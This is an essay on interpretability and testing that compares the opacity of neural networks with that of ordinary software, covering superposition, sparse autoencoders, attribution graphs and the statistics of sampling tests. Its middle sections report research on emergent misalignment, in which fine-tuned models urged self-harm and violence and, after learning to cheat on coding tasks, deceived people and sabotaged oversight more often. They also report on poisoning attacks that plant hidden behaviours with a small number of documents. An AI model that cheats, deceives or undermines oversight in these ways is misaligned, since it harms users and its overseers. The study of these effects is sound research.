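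To check for a feature, the network multiplies the two neurons' values by the two numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. For a text about French, this gives French a score of 1, tax law and Python code 0.31 each, and the other two −0.81. The network then subtracts 0.31 from every score and sets any negative result to zero, so only French has a score above zero.

The method fails when certain features occur together. A text about French cricket puts neuron 1 at 0.19 and neuron 2 at 0.59. French and cricket then score only 0.19 each, while tax law scores 0.62. After the subtraction, only tax law is left, so the network treats a report of a cricket match in French as a text about tax. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm if features rarely occur together. If each of five independent features appears in a tenth of texts, two or more occur together in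 about 8 per cent of texts, and if each appears in a fifth, the figure is 26 per cent.

Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, which gives them much more room for features. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features must overlap once a network represents more of them than it has dimensions, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, and some may still be left out. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, this arrangement lets models represent more concepts with limited computing power.

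Repairing one behaviour in such a network can damage another. Suppose someone switches off neuron 1, the only neuron that French uses, to stop the network in the table from detecting French. This works, but the network now mistakes a text about cricket for one about tax law, scoring it 0.56 for tax law and 0.35 for cricket. Deleting a function can break a program too, but a programmer can first search for every place that uses the function. Chen and colleagues studied ten automated repairs, all of which made models worse at following instructions. Overlap of this kind might explain that result, though they did not test this explanation.

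Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They trained the tiny networks on artificial data and knew in advance what the features were. With a language model, researchers have to discover the features, and nobody has fully settled what counts as one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that this was slightly circular.

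### One network that researchers decoded completely

Researchers have fully decoded a few small networks. In the best-known case, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in 2023 how a network had learned modular addition. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

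A programmer would write this as one short line. The network had arrived at a method based on rotation. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, so that each number corresponds to an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network converted its two inputs into the sines and cosines of their angles, A and B, and combined them in the way that school trigonometry prescribes:

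cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It did the same for the sine. It then gave each possible answer a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer.

One circle doesn't separate the answers well, because an answer one too high still scores 0.998. The network therefore used several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If consecutive numbers are 42 places apart on a second circle, the same wrong answer scores −0.69 there. Its total is then 0.31, compared with 2 for the right answer.

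Nanda and colleagues read this method off the weights and then tested it by interfering with the network. Removing the circles the network relied on damaged its answers, while removing all the others did not. This is about as good as reading source code, because the explanation covers every input, gives the purpose of each step, and can be checked by anyone who knows some trigonometry.

The task was unusually easy to study, however. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the researchers knew the right answer to each. Even so, the sines and cosines were spread over many neurons, and the researchers could see them only by analysing the weights as waves.

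### Extracting features from a large model

Nobody can plot the activity of a language model on a sheet of paper and look for a pentagon. Researchers instead often train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. They record the activity of one layer of the model on a great many texts. The autoencoder holds a long list of candidate directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons, and must rebuild each recording by adding up a few of them in the right amounts. Training reduces a total with two parts:

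(error in the rebuilt recording)² + penalty × (total amount of all directions used)

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each recording from a little of every direction, which would explain nothing. The penalty is smallest when the directions match whatever tends to occur separately in the model. If one plotted recordings of the two neurons in the table over many texts, most of the points would lie on five lines running out from the centre, and five directions would account for nearly all of them. Elhage and colleagues connect this to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one, which is often possible if most of the original numbers are zero.

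After researchers find a direction, people or another language model name it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and suggesting what they have in common. The name is a hypothesis. Names in source code can be wrong too, as Wentworth's argument about labels implies, but a programmer can check a function's name by reading the function, whereas a researcher can only check a feature's name by looking at more texts or by changing the feature and seeing what happens.

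### From features to a chain of causes

A list of active features does not explain how a model got from a question to an answer. For that, researchers build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others for one particular prompt. The best-known method is Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers build a replacement model. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons and a separate mechanism, called attention, that moves information between words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, explains that Circuit Tracer swaps the blocks of neurons for substitutes made of sparse features and keeps the original attention.
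2. They run the replacement on one prompt and note which features become active.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one. In the notation of *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the strength of the link from a source *s* to a target *t* is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activity of the source and *w* is its effective weight on the target.
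4. They discard weak links, group similar features and label what remains.

Suppose the prompt is "The currency of the country whose capital is Paris is the". In an invented graph, a "Paris" feature with activity 3 and a weight of 2 contributes 6 to a "France" feature, and a "capital city" feature with activity 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. If nothing else contributes, "France" has activity 7. With a weight of 0.5, it adds 3.5 to the score for the word "euro", and a "currency" feature adds 2 more. France is an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers can test this step by suppressing "France" in the original model and substituting "Japan", which should change the answer to "yen".

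An attribution graph is much closer to a programmer's trace than anything an auditor gets by chatting with a model, but it describes a stand-in for the model, whereas a debugger steps through the program that actually failed. The stand-in replaces blocks of neurons with substitutes that only approximate them, so the graph may cover only part of the mechanism, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A graph can also be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model. To check for this, *DifFRACT* (2026), which applied the idea to an image generator, switched off features one at a time in the original model and compared the effects with those its graphs had predicted.

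The work is also slow because someone has to label the features in each graph, a labour-intensive step that *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes to hand over to language models. Each graph also covers only a single prompt. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel points out that following one input through a program to its output does not make the whole system transparent, because that path may happen to be the easy one.

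### How much of a model researchers can read

Anthropic published the method in March 2025 along with a second paper that applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the second paper's finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that the model does some of its work in a form that doesn't depend on the language. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes.

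That quarter is the researchers' impression rather than a measurement. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they counted a prompt as a success if they learned something from it, even if much of the mechanism remained unexplained. For the other three-quarters, engineers trying to explain a bad answer would have had to experiment with prompts and training data, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

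Google DeepMind reported a more discouraging result in the same month. Its interpretability team compared two ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests from a model's internal activity. One used features from sparse autoencoders. The other was a linear probe, a simple tool that finds the one direction in that activity that best separates examples people have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request that differed from its examples, and the team gave autoencoders lower priority in its research.

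This was a fair test of usefulness, since a detailed account of a model's features should help with a task as simple as spotting harmful requests. It was a less complete test of legibility, because an autoencoder can find features nobody was looking for, while a probe can only look for something people have already thought of and labelled. The feature tool in AuditBench did find such a feature once, when it pointed an auditing agent towards regulation.

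In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. They found these directions by calculating how a tiny change in the model's activity at that layer would alter its chances of producing each word, immediately or later in the text, and averaging the effects over a thousand prompts. From the model's activity at a given moment, the lens produces a ranked list of words that the model is, on average, disposed to say.

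The lists can be informative. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although the model wrote neither. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left everything else unchanged, the model named rugby. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

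Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens could describe at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, with about 25 words meaningfully active at a time. For individual concepts, the median share it could describe was 6 or 7 per cent. This part had a large effect for its size. When the researchers tried to change which item the model named by altering only the readable part of a concept, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they altered only the rest.

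The unreadable part still matters. With the readable part suppressed, the model could write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Much of its routine behaviour must therefore depend on the unreadable part, and that might well include a verbal habit or a slightly too eager tone. The lens also misses concepts that need more than one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It shows which concepts are active while the model processes a given text, but not which weights would activate the same concepts on a different text.

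### Five suspects and two kinds of opacity

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes networks opaque in a way that programs are not. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) compare several positions, including those of Søgaard and Boge, who reach nearly opposite conclusions.

Søgaard separates two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. He then examines five properties that other writers have blamed:

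- size, meaning the number of weights;
- continuity, because networks calculate with continuous quantities and not symbols;
- nonlinearity, because their outputs don't rise and fall in simple proportion to their inputs;
- instrumentality, because nobody has assigned a meaning to their internal parts;
- incrementality, because they learn from small batches of data in a particular order.

Søgaard tests each of these properties by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. One example is a small decision tree, a series of if-then questions. The tree is already nonlinear, so adding nonlinearity changes nothing. Replacing one of its questions with a question about mass, which combines volume and density, doesn't make it hard to follow. Giving it a million nested questions does make it hard to follow, even though each question is still clear.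 He concludes that size alone is enough to cause inference-opacity and that none of the other four properties is.

Training-opacity comes only from incremental training. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples may have adjusted each weight, and the result can depend on an order that nobody recorded. Size alone does not make a model training-opaque, because in some simple statistical models anyone can recompute each value directly from the data, however many values there are. Søgaard makes an exception for methods that learn step by step but always end with the same model whatever the order of the examples.

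If Søgaard is right, large programs share the first kind of opacity. The Linux kernel is too big for anyone to say, in general, why it does what it does, and Søgaard holds that nothing about the opacity of networks is unique to them. Programs mostly lack the second kind. Asking how a line came to be in a file is the closest equivalent of asking how training produced a weight, and the project's records usually show how the line got there, as they did for Heartbleed.

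The pentagon supports Søgaard's view of size. It has ten weights, and a page of arithmetic explains the whole network, so superposition does not by itself make a network opaque. He also reports finding no small inference-opaque model in the literature, in answer to the objection that the five properties make a model opaque only in combination.

Even if size is enough to make a system opaque, some large systems may be more opaque than others. A reader studying one function in a large program can usually ignore most of the other code, but a single neuron in a large network carries fragments of many features. This overlap between features may be harmless in a small network and serious in a large one, and a test that adds one property at a time to a simple model can't show that. Size therefore makes both programs and networks harder to understand, but dividing a program into parts helps far more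 than dividing a network into neurons.

### When a program's behaviour has no address

Creel offers a finer set of distinctions. She describes three forms of transparency, each of which a system can have without the others:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
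- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

OpenSSL's developers had functional transparency for the heartbeat feature because its algorithm was published, but they did not see how one piece of code departed from that algorithm. Anthropic's engineers lacked run transparency while looking for the compiler bug.

Creel thinks our understanding of a trained network falls short mainly at the functional level. Engineers can trace every neuron's response to an image through a modest-sized network and so predict its classification, but they do not know the rule the network has learned. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, considers such networks opaque at the structural level as well, because nobody can say how the weights carry out what the network learned.

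Creel's most useful examples for the sceptics are handwritten programs. Climate models combine sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Developers add each new part to a working model, then adjust the whole until it works again. Many of these adjustments are kludges, local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them. Drawing on the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, Creel explains that modellers may become unable to say how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. They can follow the program line by line and still not learn this, because the behaviour comes from how the parts interact.

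Errors can go unnoticed in the same way. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors unknown to their field only by running the same calculation in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and comparing the results. Doboszewski and Elder consider simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy to be opaque, although these are based on physical equations and involve no training. They attribute some of the problems with using machine learning on images of black holes to those simulations rather than to the opacity of the learning methods.

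So ordinary programs can also behave in ways that have no single location in the code. The OpenBSD crash was another case, since no single line caused it. But each of the three weaknesses behind it was in a definite place and could be understood on its own, and correcting any one of them would have prevented the crash. Creel likewise calls the structural opacity of a large simulation an accident of its size and piecemeal growth, and says that a similar but smaller program would be easier to understand. By contrast, a neuron that takes part in many features has no meaning of its own, so researchers must first find better units to study than individual neurons.

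### Does deep learning add a second dimension?

Of these philosophers, Boge gives the most direct support to the view that the gap is real. He agrees that the way a network adjusts itself during training is too complicated to follow, as many simulations are. But he argues that networks, unlike simulations, are also opaque in what they have learned. People who write a simulation start with a conception of what they are simulating, so whatever makes the simulation succeed or fail is in its algorithm, even if the algorithm has become tangled. People who train a network start with data, and training may pick out patterns that nobody has described.

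His main example comes from particle physics. Physicists use raw measurements from a detector to calculate more informative quantities, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before anything could detect it. Older learning methods improved greatly when they were given these quantities as well as the raw measurements. A deep network did better than the older methods using only the raw measurements, and adding the calculated quantities helped it only a little. The network had apparently learned to calculate something equivalent from the raw measurements.

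Another team tried to find out which quantities such a network was using. They reweighted the data until one quantity, such as the mass, was spread evenly and gave the network no information, then checked how much its performance fell. In one simulated case, removing the mass destroyed the network's ability to tell interesting collisions from the background. In another, the network still partly succeeded until they removed a second quantity, which describes the angles at which particles fly apart. The researchers learned something about what the network had learned without looking at its weights. But they already had a list of quantities to try because they understood the simulated data. Boge worries that when a network finds something new, nobody will know which quantity to remove.

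Those who think the gap is overstated have no good equivalent in source code for the way learned behaviour is spread through weights. A programmer who inherits a kludge may not know what it was for, but somebody once did, or at least knew which failure it was meant to stop, whereas nobody ever knew the purpose of a given weight.

Boge goes too far, however, when he treats a network's internal parts as having no content of their own. He regards talk of a model inside the network as a metaphor for interpretations that people find useful, but the addition network is hard to describe that way. Its weights encoded positions on particular circles, and Nanda and colleagues made its answers worse by removing those circles but not by removing others. Gurnee and colleagues likewise changed the sport that a model named by swapping one direction for another. At least some of what networks learn is in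 the networks themselves, and how much of it researchers can find depends on how good their methods are.

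## Behaviour that nobody specified

Nanda and colleagues could tell when the addition network was wrong because each sum has one right answer. Given 60 and 70, it should output 17, their sum modulo 113. Few of the questions people ask a chatbot have a single right answer. Suppose researchers could read every feature in a language model and saw that it had softened its criticism of a business plan because the user sounded anxious. They would still have to decide whether that was a fault.

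Deciding whether a program has behaved correctly takes a specification or some other test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by where testers get them. Some testers have a formal specification. Others derive an oracle from something they already have, such as a manual or the previous version of the program. An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge that applies whatever the program is for, for example that a crash almost certainly means something has gone wrong. Testers who have none of these must judge each output themselves.

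### How a tool recognises an illegal memory access

AddressSanitizer, a tool from Google, is an implicit oracle for memory errors in C and C++ programs. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues describe how it works in *AddressSanitizer*. The compiler inserts a check before the program's reads and writes. The tool also keeps a table, called shadow memory, with one entry for every eight bytes of the program's memory. It surrounds each block the program reserves with a strip that the program must not touch.

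Suppose a program reserves 20 bytes, numbered 0 to 19. The table then looks like this:

| Bytes | Entry | What the program may use |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0 | All eight bytes |
| 8–15 | 0 | All eight bytes |
| 16–23 | 4 | The first four bytes only |
| 24 onwards | Negative | Nothing |

If the entry is 0, the program carries on. Otherwise the check takes the requested byte's position within its group of eight, counting from 0, and adds the number of bytes requested. If the sum exceeds the entry, the tool stops the program and reports the error. The entry here is 4. A request for byte 19 alone gives 3 + 1 = 4, so the program carries on. A request for byte 20 alone gives 4 + 1 = 5, so the tool stops it.

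Serebryany and colleagues say that the tool has no false positives, though they had to fix some spurious reports during development. Some low-level code reads forbidden memory on purpose, and programmers can exempt it. The Chromium browser's developers needed to do this only once. The claim dates from 2012 and doesn't cover everything added since. LLVM, the compiler project that distributes the tool, warns that its check for overflows in certain containers is "prone to false positives".

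The tool misses some real errors. If a program reserves 100 bytes and then writes to byte 500, the write may skip over the forbidden strip and land in memory the program reserved for something else. Barr and colleagues call an oracle *complete* if it accepts every correct run and *sound* if every run it accepts is correct. The basic tool is complete for memory errors but not sound, so an alarm means there is a bug, but the absence of an alarm proves little. An alarm is therefore enough to confirm an AI model's guess about old code without human judgment.

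### Little that a chatbot says amounts to a crash

Models do have a few faults of this obvious kind. Gibberish is wrong whatever the question, and so is a burst of Thai in the middle of an English answer. When a question has a known answer, testers can check the reply against it.

Testers can sometimes find a fault without knowing the right answer. In metamorphic testing, one of the methods in Barr and colleagues' survey, they check whether an expected relationship between outputs holds. For example, a tester could ask a model to rate a job application, then change only the applicant's name and ask again. If the rating changes, something is wrong, even though nobody has decided what the rating should be.

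These methods leave out most of what people want from a chatbot. For example, whether a summary omits something important depends on who will read it and why. A well-made payroll program rejects a form it has no rule for, but a chatbot will attempt a reply to nearly any text, including texts its developers never imagined. A complete specification would have to cover all of them.

### Fifty models with the same score

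In practice, developers often use a simpler standard. They hold back some of their data, train on the rest and check how many of the held-back examples the model gets right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed how much of a model's behaviour this standard leaves open. It calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-back data.

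One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two quantities to estimate from early case counts, the number of people each infected person infects per day (*b*) and the number of days an infection lasts (*D*). At first, infections grow at a daily rate of *b* − 1/*D*. If *b* is 0.5 and *D* is 5, the rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If *b* is 0.4 and *D* is 10, the rate is also 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the standard equations put the peak at about 23 per cent of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 40 per cent for the second. The fitting software returns one pair or another depending on its starting point.

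D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same code. Only the random seed differed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, did much better on the pixelated images and its copies varied less, but the spread there was still about nine times the spread on the standard test.

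They found the same thing in language. They trained five instances of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models matched human judgments about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested whether each model scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", did the same for other professions, and compared these associations with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was only 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. Nobody had specified how strong it should be, and the difference came from the random seeds.

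Two programmers given the same requirement will also write programs that differ in whatever the requirement leaves out. If the requirement is to sort customers by surname, one program may list the Smiths by age and another by the date they joined. But each program contains something that determines the order, and a reader can come across it without first wondering about Smiths. Somebody had to think of asking about gender and jobs to discover the difference between the BERT models.

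### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Underspecification concerns choices that the data leave open, but a model can also learn far more from its data than the data appear to contain. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set had 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it encouraged users to harm themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

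In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether any fine-tuning on code might worsen a model's behaviour. They reproduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, then generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question was paired with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

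Betley and colleagues also ran an intent control, which keeps the insecure code but gives an innocent reason for wanting it. They attributed the effect partly to the intentions that the examples imply. If they are right, a model can learn different things from the same code depending on the context.

The misconduct is frequent but far from constant. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport respectively. Each model answered each of 168 questions from outside its field eight times. The medicine model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the finance model 34.5 per cent and the sport model 27.3 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across questions and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict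 it.

Laboratory data may exaggerate the danger. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that people wrote naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned either, although they deceived and sabotaged oversight more often.

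Researchers have made some progress in explaining the effect. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Among the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, they found ten that strongly controlled the misconduct. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the relevant directions in a model's internal activity exist before any fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from an open training collection for the origin of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this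 account, a model that learns to give bad advice is partly learning to play a bad character. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

This work partly supports the sceptics. Researchers found a plausible cause by looking inside the model, and Wang and colleagues report that they could sometimes detect a problem from the toxic persona feature before it showed up in the answers they sampled. But they knew what to look for because Betley and colleagues had already discovered the misconduct by asking questions.

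Repair was also surprisingly easy. About 200 good examples were enough to completely suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, as far as Wang and colleagues' tests could show. But Domingues and colleagues point out that some remedies hide the problem, so the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

### How much of the rate comes from the judge

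Finding that 26.8 per cent of answers are misaligned requires judging more than a thousand answers, a job researchers usually give to another language model. Domingues and colleagues ask theirs to score each answer from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the answer shows none of the bad behaviour in question. They average all the scores the judge might have given an answer, weighted by the probability of each. Following Betley and colleagues, they count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30.

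Suppose the judge gives a 60 per cent chance to a score of 20 and a 40 per cent chance to a score of 50. The average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32, so the answer passes. It would fail with a cut-off of 40. If the researchers had drawn a single score using those probabilities, the answer would have failed six times out of ten.

The measured rate of bad behaviour also depends on how refusals are counted. Imagine 100 coherent replies, of which 40 are refusals and 12 show the bad behaviour. For dangerous requests, Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as good behaviour and would report 12 per cent. For questions with a reference answer, they leave refusals out because there is nothing to compare, and would report 12 out of 60, or 20 per cent. Both conventions are sensible, but someone had to choose them, whereas reading byte 20 of a 20-byte block requires no choice of cut-off. They also cite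 earlier work in which rates shifted substantially when other researchers rescored identical answers with different judges or thresholds.

Their own benchmark uses two judge models from different families and 3,202 test items, whereas many earlier studies used fewer than 50. It measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed considerably in which behaviours had got worse. The BERT models also differed despite matching on one measure, though here the causes included different training data as well as chance.

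### A small number of documents can be enough

Kane's claim that bad behaviour comes from large portions of the training data in combination may be right for many habits, but it is too strong as a general rule. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mixed malicious documents into the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Planting a hidden behaviour took roughly the same number of documents at every size, although the largest model's dataset was about 43 times as big as the smallest's. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data.

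This gives some learned behaviour a more definite cause than Kane allowed, since a developer could in principle remove a short list of documents and train again, which is closer to correcting a faulty line of code. But it does little to help the developer find those documents without some idea of what to search for. Souly and colleagues also planted their documents on purpose, and their largest model is small compared with the leading systems of 2026.

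Emergent misalignment seems to have one cause confined to a small dataset and another spread across the training data. A small team could read all 6,000 examples of insecure code. But if Vetter and colleagues are right, those examples did so much damage because they activated something the model had learned from ordinary stories across the web. A developer could delete the examples, but could hardly remove every story that has a villain.

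### Programs whose authors have left

Sceptics can reply that most programs have no complete specification either. Barr and colleagues write that practitioners "do not often write specifications at all, let alone a formal one". Naur goes further in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), placing a program's theory in its programmers' heads, an argument Goedecke disputes.

Naur borrows his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of something, in this sense, can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of the code deals with, and why each piece is as it is. When someone wants a change, these programmers can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thinks no set of rules could express this ability to see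 resemblances, just as no rules capture how people recognise faces or tunes.

His main example is a compiler. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it for a different computer. The second group received the annotated code, the documentation, many written design discussions and personal advice. Several of its proposals still ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have added patches that ruined the program's simple structure. The first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

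Naur says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. He considers it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and would rather have a new team throw the code away and start again. By this standard, much of the software in daily use is probably dead. The change that made FFmpeg vulnerable in 2010 looks like what happens to dead programs, since whoever reorganised the code may not have known what the older code assumed.

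This is a serious argument against treating source code as self-explanatory. But Naur's evidence is two cases, which he had experienced himself or heard about at first hand, and the compiler case shows how hard it is to extend a program well, which is a different skill from finding its faults. The other case does concern faults, in a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed them had worked on the system for years, and they relied on what they knew of it together with the annotated code. Naur's rule is also not absolute, since he accepts that a new team can build its own theory of a program, though with great effort and a risk that the theory won't match the code. The outsiders who explained Heartbleed did so without OpenSSL's developers, although they had a written standard to compare the code with.

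A trained model is harder to understand than a dead program, meaning one whose original programmers are gone, because nobody has ever had a theory of the model's parts. Its developers do have a theory of its training, which eventually let OpenAI's staff explain the goblins.

### Do published rules count as a specification?

OpenAI's Model Spec fits the definition of a specification, since people wrote it in ordinary language, separately from any model, and it describes what a model should and should not do. Its advice against sycophancy also partly served as a specification when GPT-4o began to flatter its users.

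Such a document is not unusually vague by the standards of software. Barr and colleagues describe most written documentation as partial and ambiguous, and think it matters for testing mainly because developers are more likely to write it than a formal specification. The sceptics are right that a chatbot with published rules is about as well specified as many ordinary programs.

Some rules are easier to check than others. A ban on the word "goblin" is easy to enforce. Sycophancy takes more effort, but Domingues and colleagues test for it and other behaviours by scoring answers against a reference answer, with roughly 400 test items for each behaviour. They consider it easier to judge an answer for one named behaviour than to judge whether it is broadly misaligned. Written rules help because they name the behaviours to test. D'Amour and colleagues similarly recommend stating the required behaviour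 and testing it directly, instead of relying on a good score on held-back data to guarantee it.

Naur's argument suggests a limit to this. He says that people can follow a rule well or badly, and that if following it well required further rules, those would need rules of their own, without end. Someone applying a rule against flattery still has to decide whether calling a nervous beginner's first short story "promising" breaks it. Adding examples to the rule helps with similar cases, but someone then has to decide which cases are similar.

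Published rules are also connected to a model much more loosely than a standard is to a program. In OpenSSL, a single comparison now enforces the heartbeat rule, but no particular weights in a model enforce the rule against flattery. Developers train the model to follow the rule and then check a sample of its answers, but it may follow the rule on all 400 test items and still break it on the next question.

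Emergent misalignment shows that developers can miss bad behaviour even when the rules are clear. Robbing a bank is obviously bad advice, but a developer who had fine-tuned a model on car maintenance would have had no particular reason to ask it about money, and so might not have discovered that it gave this advice.

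## What sampling tests and proofs can establish

A model that passes all 400 items on a test for flattery could still flatter a user in its next answer, but we can reasonably conclude that it does so in fewer than one answer out of 100. A model that flattered users in one answer out of 100 would have only about a 1.8 per cent chance (0.99^400) of passing every item.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets, and testers draw *n* of those inputs independently, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, testers reject every value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. They can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most *p* when

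(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, this is about 3 ÷ *p*. With 400 good answers, the limit is 0.75 per cent, or one answer in 134.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The 95 per cent means that the method will pass at most one in twenty systems that fail more often than the limit. If one test fails, the testers need more tests to make the same claim. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, they need about 4,740 tests with only that one failure.

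The calculation needs independent samples from the kind of use that matters and a reliable way to judge each output. It doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it works equally well for a language model and a payroll program. To defend their third premise, that sampling gives models a guarantee that code lacks, the sceptics would have to show that something about code makes the calculation fail.

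### The argument from the number of paths

Symons and Horner claim to have found such an obstacle. Symons and Alvarado's argument against certifying software statistically builds on theirs, including the example of a 1,000-line program with about 10<sup>30</sup> paths. Symons and Horner estimate that, at one path a second, 300 lines is the most anyone could test exhaustively, allowing five to ten years for the job. A program of that length has 2<sup>30</sup> paths, which they give as roughly 10<sup>8</sup>. The correct figure is nearly 1.1 billion, which would take 34 years to test. The limit should therefore be about 280 lines, which slightly strengthens their point.

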